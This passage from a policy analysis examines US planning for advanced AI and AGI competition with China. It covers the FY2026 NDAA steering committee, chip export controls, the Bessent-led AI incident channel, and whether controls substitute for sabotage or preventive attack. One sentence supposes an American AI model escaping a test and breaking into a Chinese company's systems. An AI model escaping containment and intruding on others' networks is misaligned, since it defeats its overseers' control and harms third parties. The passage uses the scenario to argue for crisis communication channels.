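Congress, not the Pentagon, started the most direct official planning for AGI. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, told the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it. The text, available in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives it six tasks:

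1. Write a policy for how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI.
2. Forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI.
3. Assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Study what would happen if the Pentagon built advanced AI into its own networks.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting it at acceptable risk, with ways for people to override it.
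6. Analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and develop options and strategies "to defend against such use."

Four of the six tasks are about the technology or the Pentagon's own use of it. The sixth would cover repairing networks before a Chinese AGI system could attack them. It doesn't obviously cover stopping China from building the system, because Congress asked for defenses against adversaries' use of AI, not their development of it. An official who wanted to study sabotage could still argue that acting early is the best defense.

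The committee's membership may matter as much as its tasks. The act names the second-ranking officers of the services and the under secretaries for research, purchasing, intelligence and finance. It doesn't name the under secretary for policy, whose office handles relations with allies and rivals, or anyone from the State Department. Unless the secretary of defense adds people from elsewhere in the Pentagon, the committee will consist mostly of people who know about weapons, budgets and intelligence. It may then lack someone like the diplomat who made the strongest arguments in 1964 against attacking China's nuclear program.

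The committee must submit a report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. Its authority ends on December 31, 2027, so a president facing a Chinese breakthrough after that might have no such body to consult.

Lawfare reports that the same act also directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced American AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. This is deterrence by denial, and it shows that Congress takes sabotage of AI seriously.

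The White House published a technology strategy in August 2026. *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military* (Tucker, 2026) connects the strategy with deterring China and points to its provisions for encouraging innovation. Like the Pentagon's usual response, encouraging innovation speeds up American AI without affecting China's.

### Talks with Beijing

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government reported the agreement in its own account of the meeting, but it included no inspections or penalties. The Pentagon had little reason to object, because it had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep people involved in such decisions.

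Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Economic officials took charge of the talks. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng during trade negotiations in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue between the two countries on AI, although Biden's officials had held one in Geneva in 2024.

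Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump sounded much less interested. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Two days later the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round in November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum fits the National Defense Strategy's offer of military talks.

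The channel had produced little by late November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents were serious enough to report or what should happen after a warning. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule on rented chips took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved. On November 24 the Chinese outlet Caixin still reported that the next round of AI talks was set for that month.

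Even a working channel would help more in some crises than in others. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, a quick warning could stop Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a link like this in place before a crisis. But a Chinese company six months from AGI would have no incident to report if its training run was going to plan. The dialogue might be more useful in that case, since Bessent wants it to cover checks on advanced models before release. He also says it should help both countries manage shared risks and misunderstandings.

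### Whether there are plans for sabotage or attack

None of these export rules, laws or agreements includes a plan to sabotage or attack Chinese AI facilities. The public proposals to prepare such operations come from outside the government, mainly from CNAS, SCSP, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

As with the Pentagon's published strategies, this absence is weak evidence. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, became public in 2010 only because it spread to other computers and security researchers found it. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

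CNAS's advice is a slightly better clue. Jacob Stokes, a former official, was still urging agencies to start preparing for a possible intervention, so he presumably either didn't know of any advanced planning for one or couldn't mention it.

### A step toward force or a replacement for it

Chip controls could be a first step toward force. Iran, for example, had been under American sanctions for decades before the 2025 strike. BIS now wants to slow the training of Chinese models, and officials who hold that goal may look for something stronger if the controls fail. There are signs that they are failing. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one popular ranking fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent.

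The new rule could also leave a future president with fewer peaceful options. If a Chinese company were training its model on rented American chips in Malaysia, Washington could press the data center's owner to cut the company off. Once Chinese companies have moved their work onto Chinese chips at home, the United States can stop that work only through negotiation, sabotage or attack.

China might also be the one to use force. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan's leaders chose to attack before the country's reserves ran out. China needs chips less urgently than Japan needed oil, since it can make some of its own and its armed forces can fight without the newest ones.

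But there is also good evidence that the controls are a substitute for force. Washington loosened them three times between May 2025 and January 2026, once in exchange for rare earths. If they were the start of an escalation, they should have kept getting tighter. Morrison Foerster does see a clear trend toward tighter controls since 2022, but says it has come "in fits and starts." Bessent leads the AI talks with China, and his department helped write the rule on rented chips, which makes it easier for him to trade changes to the rule for Chinese concessions. He has not done so yet. Xi asked for looser chip controls as one of his main requests in September, and Washington tightened them two months later.

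Not everyone who thinks the controls are failing wants to use force. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to station staff at American AI companies and get new models before the public does. The Pentagon also told Congress in December 2025 that it was "logical" for China's military power to grow with its economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'* (2025). Officials preparing the case for a preventive war probably wouldn't describe China's rise that way.

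In theory, the controls could make a preventive attack either more or less tempting. In the earlier invented example of a permanent Chinese lead, waiting was worth 40 points and bombing 50. If chip controls cut China's chance of getting AGI first from 60 to 45 percent, waiting is worth 55 points, more than bombing. But the controls also make destroyed chips harder to replace. If bombing then left China with a 10 percent chance instead of 20, it would be worth 90 − 30 = 60 points, again more than waiting. The controls therefore discourage an attack only if they slow China's progress more than they slow its recovery from a strike.

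The record so far fits the substitute reading better. Washington has used chip controls for four years and has responded to gaps in them with new rules or guidance. But American companies were ahead throughout, so no president has yet had to decide what to do if the controls failed and China was about to take the lead.
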